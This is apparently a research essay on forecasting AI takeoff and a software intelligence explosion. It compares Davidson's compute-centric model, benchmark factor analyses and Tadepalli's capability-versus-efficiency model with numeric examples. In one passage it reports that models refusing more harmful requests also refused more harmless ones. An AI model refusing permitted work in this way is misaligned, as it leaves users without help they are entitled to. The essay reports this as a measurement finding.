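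The critic also questions how far this lesson applies outside the model. Changing the gap while holding everything else fixed shows the effect of the gap alone, but in the real world, whatever slows takeoff may also change other things that affect the date.

If AI runs into practical obstacles after automating the easy tasks, takeoff will be slower, which a forecaster could represent by widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. But the same obstacles might make it harder for abundant AI work on some research tasks to compensate for scarce human work on others, which might lower the elasticity of substitution in research from 0.67 to 0.44. The greatest possible speedup would then fall from 8-fold to about 3.5-fold with half of research automated, and from 1,000-fold to about 63-fold with 90% automated. If AI is also costly to integrate, customers may not pay for long, expensive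 reasoning, in which case developers couldn't use extra running compute to make up for less training. Entering all three changes in the Full Takeoff Model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation, even though the full requirement hasn't changed.

The example uses hand-picked values and doesn't refute the mechanism. If all else is equal, AI that helps with research earlier should bring later milestones forward. But a forecaster who learns that takeoff will be slow can't infer from this that all else is equal. To conclude that full automation will come sooner, the forecaster also has to believe that the causes of a slow takeoff are mostly unrelated to other causes of delay. Davidson's Monte Carlo test does include correlations, but the three he lists as most important concern investment, the full requirement and the gap, and none of them links a wide gap to a low elasticity.

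The post also claims that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve. Davidson found it hard to get such a long takeoff from the model unless full automation required at least 10³⁸ operations. He also argues, independently of the simulation, that AI progress is already fast and will probably speed up, so a task still out of reach after ten more years must be very hard.

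The argument's weak point is that tasks can be hard to automate for reasons other than compute. Suppose the remaining tasks need only moderate amounts of compute, but also need data that companies take many years to collect. Investors might lose patience, which would slow progress further. Takeoff could then last more than ten years even with a modest compute requirement. The Full Takeoff Model has no separate input for data, so its failure to produce this outcome is not evidence against a slow takeoff of this kind.

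### Errors that every run shares

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right value for a number in the model, such as the width of the gap. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right equations. The *GATE* paper makes this distinction and accepts that sensitivity analyses "cannot fully address deeper structural limitations". Drawing the gap's width at random from one to eight orders of magnitude covers much of the parameter uncertainty, but not the chance that a missing input, such as data, determines when the last tasks are automated.

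The model leaves out the creation of new kinds of work that AI can't do. A forecaster could raise the full requirement to include this work, as Davidson's full report suggests. But the number of new tasks depends on how long automation takes, which the model is supposed to forecast, so the requirement would have to change during the run.

Davidson adjusted the results by hand to correct for some structural errors. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't produce. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work. His final median stayed at three years, but he judged that the simulation had left out a substantial part of the uncertainty, and his range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened from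 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

Comparing separate models gives another rough measure of structural error. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Such comparisons test only the assumptions on which the models differ. Kwa found that his simpler model supported much of the AI Futures Model's forecast, but both models use effective compute to determine how much work AI can automate.

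Assuming that tasks are automated in a single order is an error of this kind. Davidson's 10,000 runs space the thresholds differently, but in every run, a system trained with 10³⁴ units of effective compute can do everything that a system trained with 10³³ can do. No run contains two systems that can each do a task the other can't, so the simulation assigns that possibility zero probability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* acknowledges in a footnote that a one-dimensional model predicts a faster takeoff. If that is right, the chance of a takeoff longer than 12.5 years is higher than the simulation's 10%, and running it another 10,000 times would not correct the figure.

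## Checking whether tasks become automatable in one order

If a single number determines which tasks AI can do, a system can do every task that systems with the same or a lower number can do. Forecasters can check this by looking for order violations, which are pairs of AI systems already in use that can each do a task the other can't. For example, one system might be able to write a certain program but not read a floor plan, while another can read the plan but not write the program. Whichever task is harder, one of the two systems can do it but can't do the easier one.

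A forecaster can count violations of the order, fit a statistical model with a single ability and inspect what it leaves unexplained, or compare systems that have equal scores.

### What counts as a violation

Tasks can become automatable in a single order even if that order doesn't match how difficult people find them. Epoch AI noted that the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that typically take people about two minutes. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. These results contradict any order based on how long tasks take people, but a one-number model can fit them by giving the computer tasks higher thresholds than the reading tasks.

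In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. He found writing an article much easier than rebuilding the web interface of *GATE*, but expected AI to manage the interface about a year before the article. The order he expected differs from how hard he found the tasks, but that doesn't contradict the one-number assumption either.

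The dates when tasks were automated can't show on their own that there is a single order either, because a forecaster can set the thresholds afterwards to match any sequence of dates. The evidence has to come from comparing general-purpose systems. A narrow system like AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, violates the order when compared with almost any chatbot.

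Luck also produces apparent violations. If a system succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and at a hard one 20% of the time, it will fail the easy one and pass the hard one in 2% of attempts. A forecaster therefore has to compare the number of violations with the number expected by chance.

Benchmark scores need similar care. Ho and colleagues predict the score of an AI model *m* on a benchmark *b* from the formula

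score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ here is an S-shaped function running from 0% to 100%. Take two benchmarks with a difficulty of 2, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 3. A model with a capability of 1 scores 27% on the first and 5% on the other, while a model with a capability of 3 scores 73% and 95%. The benchmarks have swapped places although a single number determines every score. Under this formula the ranking of the *models* can't change from one benchmark to another, so that is the ranking to check.

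Epoch AI compared these rankings for pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this implies that two typical benchmarks rank about 23% of pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. Some of the 23% must be due to luck or differences in how people ran the tests, but violations are clearly common among systems close in ability.

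### Fitting a single ability

Researchers can use factor analysis instead of counting pairs. It finds a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. If the one-number assumption is right, a single factor should be enough, and the remaining errors should have no pattern.

Ho and colleagues' single capability scale explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also predicts time horizon, which was not in the scale's own data. Across models that METR had tested, capability on this scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

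The errors do have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies train their models for different things.

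Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied a related method, principal component analysis, to much the same data. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation. The largest component covered about half of the variation and had positive weights for every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second largest had positive weights for tasks in which AI operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

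This "Claudiness" component was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data, but the method may have understated it. Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which tends to smooth out each model's unusual features.

Larger analyses in 2026 differ on how much one factor leaves out. The strongest result for a single factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 language models and ten popular benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, every benchmark correlated strongly with it, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them measure the same thing.

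In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They fitted six possible factor structures and tested how well each predicted held-out answers, measured by the chance that it assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. With one general factor, the chance was 90%. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised it to 95%. Six separate factors with no general one also reached 95%, but they reproduced the correlations between answers less well. The data therefore support a general ability together with abilities specific to each benchmark.

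The general factor rose with model size much more reliably than raw scores did (0.97 compared with 0.53, where 1 is perfect). That favours using one number for the overall trend. But Hardy and colleagues also found that gains from scaling on one benchmark could come with losses on another. If a larger model loses an ability, tasks are no longer nested as the automation curve requires.

The share of variation that a single factor explains is a poor test by itself of whether one number is enough. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. One factor explained 47% of the variation, close to Epoch AI's "about half", but the fit was poor by standard measures. An acceptable fit required three factors, which together explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also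 tended to refuse more harmless ones, so no single scale from worse to better could describe them. These benchmarks measure behaviour rather than ability and have no direct bearing on automation, but the results show that one factor can explain about half of the variation whether or not a one-number model works.

The choice of tests also affects the answer. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of evaluating AI, reports that one 2023 study found three factors in language models' scores and another that year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts to test collections too narrow to reveal the structure of AI's abilities.

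### Correlation from progress over time

Test scores can correlate strongly even when the abilities behind them are unrelated. Almost every 2026 model beats almost every 2022 model on almost every test, so a sample covering both years will show a large general factor.

To calculate the size of this effect, suppose there are ten unrelated abilities. Developers improve each by ten points a year, and individual models' scores vary around each trend with a standard deviation of five points, independently across abilities. The table shows what a researcher would find after testing models released evenly over different periods.

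| Period covered by the models | Correlation between any two abilities | Share of variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 | 86% |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 61% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 17% |

Across four years of models, ten unrelated abilities give a larger general factor than the 75% found in the study of 156 models. A factor of that size would therefore appear whether or not the abilities were related, though the one in the study may still be real.

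Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

Differences in model size have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in leaderboard scores appeared to stand in for model scale. Kearns built a statistical model in which scale influences several abilities and those abilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, the fit improved, and predictions for tests left out of the analysis were more accurate than those of an existing method based on scaling laws.

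A defender of one-number forecasting could argue that these results support it. The forecast concerns change over time, and if scale and better algorithms raise every ability together, one number can track them all. That argument holds as long as the abilities keep rising together, which depends on why they do. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford the work.

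Past benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the automation curve is much more reliable in the deep one. In the contingent world, if a developer stopped buying training data on legal work, its models would stop improving at legal tasks while its effective compute and its scores on other tasks kept rising. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although it is also compatible with training on one task carrying over well to others.

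### Differences between kinds of work

A forecast that assumes tasks become automatable in one order still has to place every kind of work in that order. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In March 2025, horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year.

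A 40- to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, the threshold for a computer-use task is 2.1 to 2.7 orders of magnitude higher than for a programming task that takes people equally long. This difference between two kinds of office work is more than half of Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude. A forecaster who sets the whole curve from programming horizons will probably put the upper thresholds too low.

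The individual estimates are rough. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own programming tasks. AI has also improved at operating computers since then. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

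All of this is consistent with a single order. One number could determine performance on both kinds of work even if computer use stayed two years behind. It could also do so for skills that improve at different rates, if their thresholds are spaced differently. The self-driving figure can't test the assumption, because Tesla's software is a separate system from the language models that write programs. A violation would require the lag to differ between systems with the same overall score.

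### Systems with equal scores

Comparing systems with similar scores removes most of the correlation that comes from time and scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index built from mathematics benchmarks, Astra set a record of 170. On a version built from software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. At 15 points a year, Fable's lead in software engineering equals about two and a half months of progress, and the gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five. The ranking reverses in software engineering, but an error of this size hardly matters in a forecast measured in years.

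Benchmarks that go into the index are a lenient test, however, because the index is fitted to them. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on tasks from outside the index. They used jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard for human employees. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average. The one-number assumption predicts such similar results because the two models have nearly equal index scores.

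A month later, their successors performed differently from each other. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although their ECI scores were roughly equal. A forecaster who knew only those scores would have expected similar results.

This is the clearest published failure of the equal-score prediction, but the 17 points are less direct evidence about the automation curve than they appear. The percentages measure how much of the required quality an output has, while the curve counts tasks that AI can do well enough to take over. None of the six models in the November study met the employee standard on any task. By that standard, neither system had automated any of the tasks, so the curve would have been right about both. By the lower standard of a contractor, two Claude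 models passed on one task, the analysis of a data centre. Whether two systems violate the order can therefore depend on the standard an employer requires.

An order violation also requires the ranking of two systems to reverse on other tasks. If one system is better across a single set of tasks, the index might just have underrated it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports some reversals. Its benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering, as Lee had found with its predecessor.

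Raising the index score of either model would therefore correct one comparison and worsen the other. The weakness in software engineering is also less likely to be luck because it recurs, and it fits the idea that developers' priorities shape what their systems can do. But Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and Epoch AI's tasks come from a single employer, so neither set can show how often such reversals happen across the economy.

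A better test would use the forecast's pass mark and compare systems that several developers released within a few months of each other. Researchers would match the systems on an index that excludes the tasks under test, and choose those tasks before seeing any results. Otherwise, anyone who searches enough benchmarks will find two systems with equal index scores and very different results on one of them.

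### The tasks that nobody can test yet

Order violations are visible only among tasks that some systems can do and others can't. If every system fails a set of tasks, the thresholds for those tasks could be anywhere above today's level, in any order. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system was Claude Fable 5, whose work human judges rated at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. It failed the rest, and its pass-or-fail results don't indicate which of those will become automatable next.

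Data are also scarce just below the limit of what AI can do. METR's original set of tasks had only 14 that take people between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*, and the best systems' horizons passed through that range in 2025. A success rate near 50% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so only a very large difference between two systems would stand out.

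Benchmarks also leave out much of the work that will probably be automated last. Benchmark developers need tasks they can run often and grade automatically, so they favour tidy problems with definite answers. METR points out that management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills its chosen benchmarks don't cover. Tasks with definite answers also suit reinforcement learning, so AI developers can use the same method to improve performance on many of them. Scores on these tasks may therefore correlate more strongly with one another than with performance on the work that benchmarks leave out.

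This is a problem for takeoff forecasts because full automation depends on the last tasks. METR expects the date and speed of automation to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated, but it had few benchmarks with short horizons to estimate that progress from. A factor that explains 75% of the variation on ten popular benchmarks could explain much less of it among the last 10% of tasks.

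### Whether violations average out

The best defense of the automation curve is that it doesn't have to be right about individual tasks. Suppose two systems can each do 500 of 1,000 equally valuable tasks, and 400 of these are the same. Each can do 100 tasks that the other can't, which makes 10,000 pairs of tasks that violate the order. Yet both systems can do 50% of the work, so a curve that gives only the share of work is right about both. Ho and colleagues' method also allows for such differences, because it uses average scores. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly get the same score, even if they have only 20 correct answers in common.

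Averaging works if the deviations are many, small and independent. Suppose the curve predicts that AI can do 50% of tasks, and chance determines which ones. If there are 10,000 tasks and each is determined independently, the share AI can actually do will almost always be within about one percentage point of 50%. If the tasks instead fall into ten equal groups, and AI can do either all or none of the tasks in each group, the typical error is about 16 points. The data look more like the second case, since tasks within software engineering, vision and computer use rise or lag together.

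Deviations can also all go in the same direction. Suppose a 15-point rise in ECI used to come with a rise of ten percentage points in the share of tasks automated, split evenly between work with checkable answers and work without. If developers then put all their effort into the checkable half, ECI might still rise by 15 points a year, because it relies heavily on checkable tests, but the automated share would rise by only about five percentage points. More data on the checkable half would make the forecast look more precise without correcting this error.

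Even when the total share of automatable tasks is right, it can matter which tasks make it up. Suppose two systems can each do half of all cognitive tasks, but one can do 70% of AI research and the other 30%. Under Amdahl's law, the first could speed up research by a factor of 3.3 and the second by 1.4, so the feedback loop would run at quite different rates even though both systems are at the same point on the curve.

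Users can also combine systems. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a firm that uses both systems can automate 600 tasks, while either system alone can automate 500. On Davidson's curve with a gap of four orders of magnitude, moving from 50% to 60% automation with a single system would take almost half an order of magnitude more effective compute. When each system can automate tasks the other can't, automation can therefore arrive earlier than a curve fitted to the best single system predicts.

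The averaging argument is weakest near the top of the curve. Under Amdahl's law, an error of one percentage point at 50% barely changes the speedup, from 2 to 2.04, but if the curve gives 99% when the true share is 98%, the speedup is 50 instead of 100. By then few tasks remain to average over, and they may well remain for the same reason, such as a need for data that nobody has collected.

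## Modelling the range of tasks and the cost of AI work separately

Even if tasks become automatable in one fixed order, a one-number model can misjudge how much AI labour is available for the tasks AI can do. The cost of running AI may fall faster or slower than the range of tasks it can do grows.

*GATE* uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" on each of those tasks. The number of digital workers is the compute used to run AI on the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. If a task gets 10²⁸ operations a year and matching one person takes 10²⁴, AI supplies the equivalent of 10,000 workers. In the model, software efficiency multiplies the compute used for training and for running AI, so every software advance raises both figures.

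A real advance may improve only the range of tasks AI can do or only the cost of its work. If engineers cut the cost of running existing systems tenfold without adding abilities, *GATE* has to treat this as a tenfold gain in software efficiency. Once developers have trained an AI model with ten times the effective compute, *GATE*'s automated share of tasks rises by about 15 percentage points at the default settings, although the true share hasn't changed. *GATE* underestimates automation if a new design can do work that no earlier system could but makes old tasks only 1.2 times cheaper. It then adds about one percentage point, however much new work the design can do.

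Epoch AI accepts that automation could therefore arrive earlier or later than *GATE* implies, and that this error could distort investment decisions in the model. It kept a single index because too little is known about how efficiency gains relate to breakthroughs that let AI do new tasks.

The range of tasks AI can do and the cost of AI work are hard to model separately, partly because efficiency improvements can lead to capability improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call an advance an efficiency improvement if a new system uses less compute to do roughly what older ones did, and a capability improvement if the system can do new things or do old things better. But a developer who can train more efficiently can use the savings to train a larger system, which will often have new abilities. Capability improvements are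 also hard to measure. For example, ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 modified for conversation, with a convenient interface, and nobody has a good way to measure how much progress that was.

### Research as a single stock

Most models of a software intelligence explosion avoid the problem by measuring all research effort in one unit. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the simplest version, for a world in which AI does all the research:

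research effort = compute × efficiency

With compute fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one and slows if it is below one.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. If that pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some physical limit has to stop it first. The value of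 *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Progress can be very fast for a while even if *r* is below one. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort in a single unit. If research depends only on total effort, a thousand people who each contribute a thousandth as much as a given researcher can fully replace that researcher. The standard model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one, even if the weak AI can't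 do some of the work at all.

The objection matters most before full automation. Eth and Davidson start their calculation when AI can already do every research task, so extra copies can help with all of them. Their model is much less informative about how research reaches that point, or what happens if it never quite does.

### Tadepalli's task model

Tadepalli replaces the single stock with a range of research tasks. A fixed number of people can do any of them. A fixed stock of chips runs copies of the best AI, which can do only some. Two quantities describe the AI:

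- capability, α, is the share of research tasks it can do;
- efficiency, ν, is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

Both depend on a level of technology, *A*:

α = 1 − *A*^(−μ)

ν = *c* × *A*^η

Here *c* is a constant, μ sets how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks, and η sets how quickly AI work gets cheaper. If μ is 0.5, for example, technology has to improve fourfold to halve the human share. Capability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

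Technology itself improves through research:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*R* is research output, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for people or AIs duplicating one another's work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, much like the parameter of the same name in Kwa's model for METR. Some of the easiest gains in AI are already gone; for example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

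The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, lies between zero and one. A laboratory assigns its people and chips to tasks in whatever way produces the most research. If AI labour is plentiful enough, people do only the tasks AI can't. If AI can do many tasks but has few chips to run on, people also help with tasks AI could do.

The table shows how much research a laboratory could produce under this rule, compared with what its people would produce alone. The figures come from Tadepalli's formula with σ at his baseline of 0.61. Each column represents an amount of AI labour relative to the human workforce.

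| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 960 | about 130,000 |

If half of the tasks are automated, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human workforce raises research output by only about a third, because people still do the other half. If AI labour is instead fixed at 10 times the human workforce, automating 99% of tasks rather than 90% adds essentially nothing, because the laboratory already gets all the work that its people and chips can supply.

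An explosion therefore needs both quantities to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

efficiency condition: λη > β

capability condition: λμ > (1 − σ)β

If the number of AI researchers grows fast enough but AI can't do some research tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit research, which is the Baumol effect. AI could also be able to do nearly everything while the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to sustain accelerating progress. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. In standard models of economic growth through research, a fixed population of researchers can't sustain exponential progress, let alone accelerate it.

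Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a measure of returns, which must exceed one for the condition to hold. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling set by human work, which is the research output possible with unlimited AI labour. The smaller of the two determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

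These are conditions for self-sustaining acceleration with chips and staff held fixed. Takeoff could still be fast if one of them isn't met, because research can speed up a great deal before the weaker side limits it, and in reality companies would also be buying chips.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists. According to Tadepalli, that paper also distinguishes capability from efficiency, but focuses on measuring directly how strongly progress responds to each. Tadepalli's approach needs more assumptions about how research works, but can make more use of historical data.

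### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ or β separately. But a forecaster can compare growth rates. AI has improved at a fairly steady pace while the number of researchers has grown very quickly, which suggests that the extra researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of the work. In an explosion, AI has to replace that growth in researchers. Efficiency therefore needs to grow at least as fast as research labour did:

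efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research labour

Tadepalli estimates research labour from staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he takes a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, which Gundlach and colleagues found fell 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Only this estimate concerns the cost of *running* AI, which determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips supports. The other three concern training and share the remaining weight equally. Two of them imply gains of about 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold a year for image recognition. The third counts only the language-model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, which total just 2.6-fold over the whole period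 from 2012 to 2023.

Capability is harder to model, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli uses task length instead. He assumes AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. If he also knows how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, he can convert a longer horizon into a larger automated share of those hours, with a ten-hour task counting as much as ten one-hour tasks.

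For that spread he assumes a Pareto tail, a distribution in which each doubling of length removes the same fraction of what remains. Above four hours,

share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* ∝ *T*^(−*k*)

His estimate of *k* is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work people still do. If people do 40% of research today, they would do about 16% after one doubling and 6.5% after two.

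Some of the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs, which an explosion with fixed hardware wouldn't have. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software, following Whitfill and colleagues, and counts only that part:

capability returns = *k* × software share × growth of time horizon ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

The inputs are as follows. Growth rates are yearly and continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by e^0.92.

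| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Pareto index *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

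The baseline has efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. When cumulative research doubles, AI labour grows about 2.1-fold, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing, and the limit set by human work rises about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. The median for capability returns was 2.01, well below the baseline, because the ranges for *k* and σ extend much further down than up.

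| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Considered separately, the capability condition holds in 85% of draws and the efficiency condition in 56%. Tadepalli doesn't regard 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published estimates and nobody knows how well those estimates describe current AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker side, as it was in 80% of draws.

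The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The baseline for efficiency depends heavily on which estimates are averaged. Efficiency returns rise from 1.07 to about 1.26 if the estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains is dropped and the others keep their relative weights. They fall to about 0.1 if that estimate is used alone. The estimate is an outlier, but a forecaster can't simply dismiss it, because gains that depend on growing training runs would stop if hardware were fixed. However, it measures efficiency in training, while the model's efficiency baseline should reflect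 the cost of running AI.

The choice of workforce matters just as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If the relevant researchers are spread across the sector rather than concentrated in a few companies, efficiency returns are above four, far outside the simulated range. The growth rates also cover different periods, since most of the training estimates go back to 2012 and most of the staff numbers begin in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, the ratio understates the returns.

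### Comparison with the one-number estimates

Tadepalli's efficiency returns are the same kind of quantity as *r* in the one-number models, applied to the cost of running AI. Estimates of *r* come from several areas of computing. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision in a 2025 paper on how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion might be. Ho and Whitfill used vision and language models, among others, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and a 2024 paper by Erdil and colleagues used computer chess.

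| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | Weighted average of four estimates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

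Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* is probably above one. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that the data can settle the question, because the available measures of research effort and software progress are both very imperfect. Most of the ranges in the table include values above and below one, so an explosion was already in doubt before Tadepalli split the effective-compute number into two.

In his simulation, the split changes the answer only modestly. If AI research becomes fully automated, no human work remains to slow progress, so the capability condition no longer applies and only the efficiency condition has to hold. It holds in 56% of draws, while both conditions hold in 49%. Whether the automation curve reaches 100% or only approaches it therefore changes the result by seven percentage points, though it greatly changed the dates in earlier comparisons.

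The split matters more to forecasters who count new abilities as extra efficiency, as Eth and Davidson do. They treat a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's total mental output as much as doubling efficiency would, and they consider new abilities much more important than pure efficiency gains. Suppose *r* is 0.8 from efficiency alone and 1.6 when the value of newly automatable tasks is included. The one-number model then forecasts an explosion, but in Tadepalli's model progress eventually slows because an AI that can do more tasks still has too few chips to run on.

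Which of them is right depends on what the new abilities are. If they let AI take over tasks that people were doing, Tadepalli's separate condition applies. If they only make AI better at its existing tasks, his model also counts the improvement as efficiency, and the disagreement mostly disappears.

### One technology level and one order of tasks

Tadepalli's model is still a one-number model of the automation curve, because tasks become automatable in one order, from short to long, as technology improves. But he drops the assumption that the range of tasks AI can do and the cost of AI work improve at the same rate.

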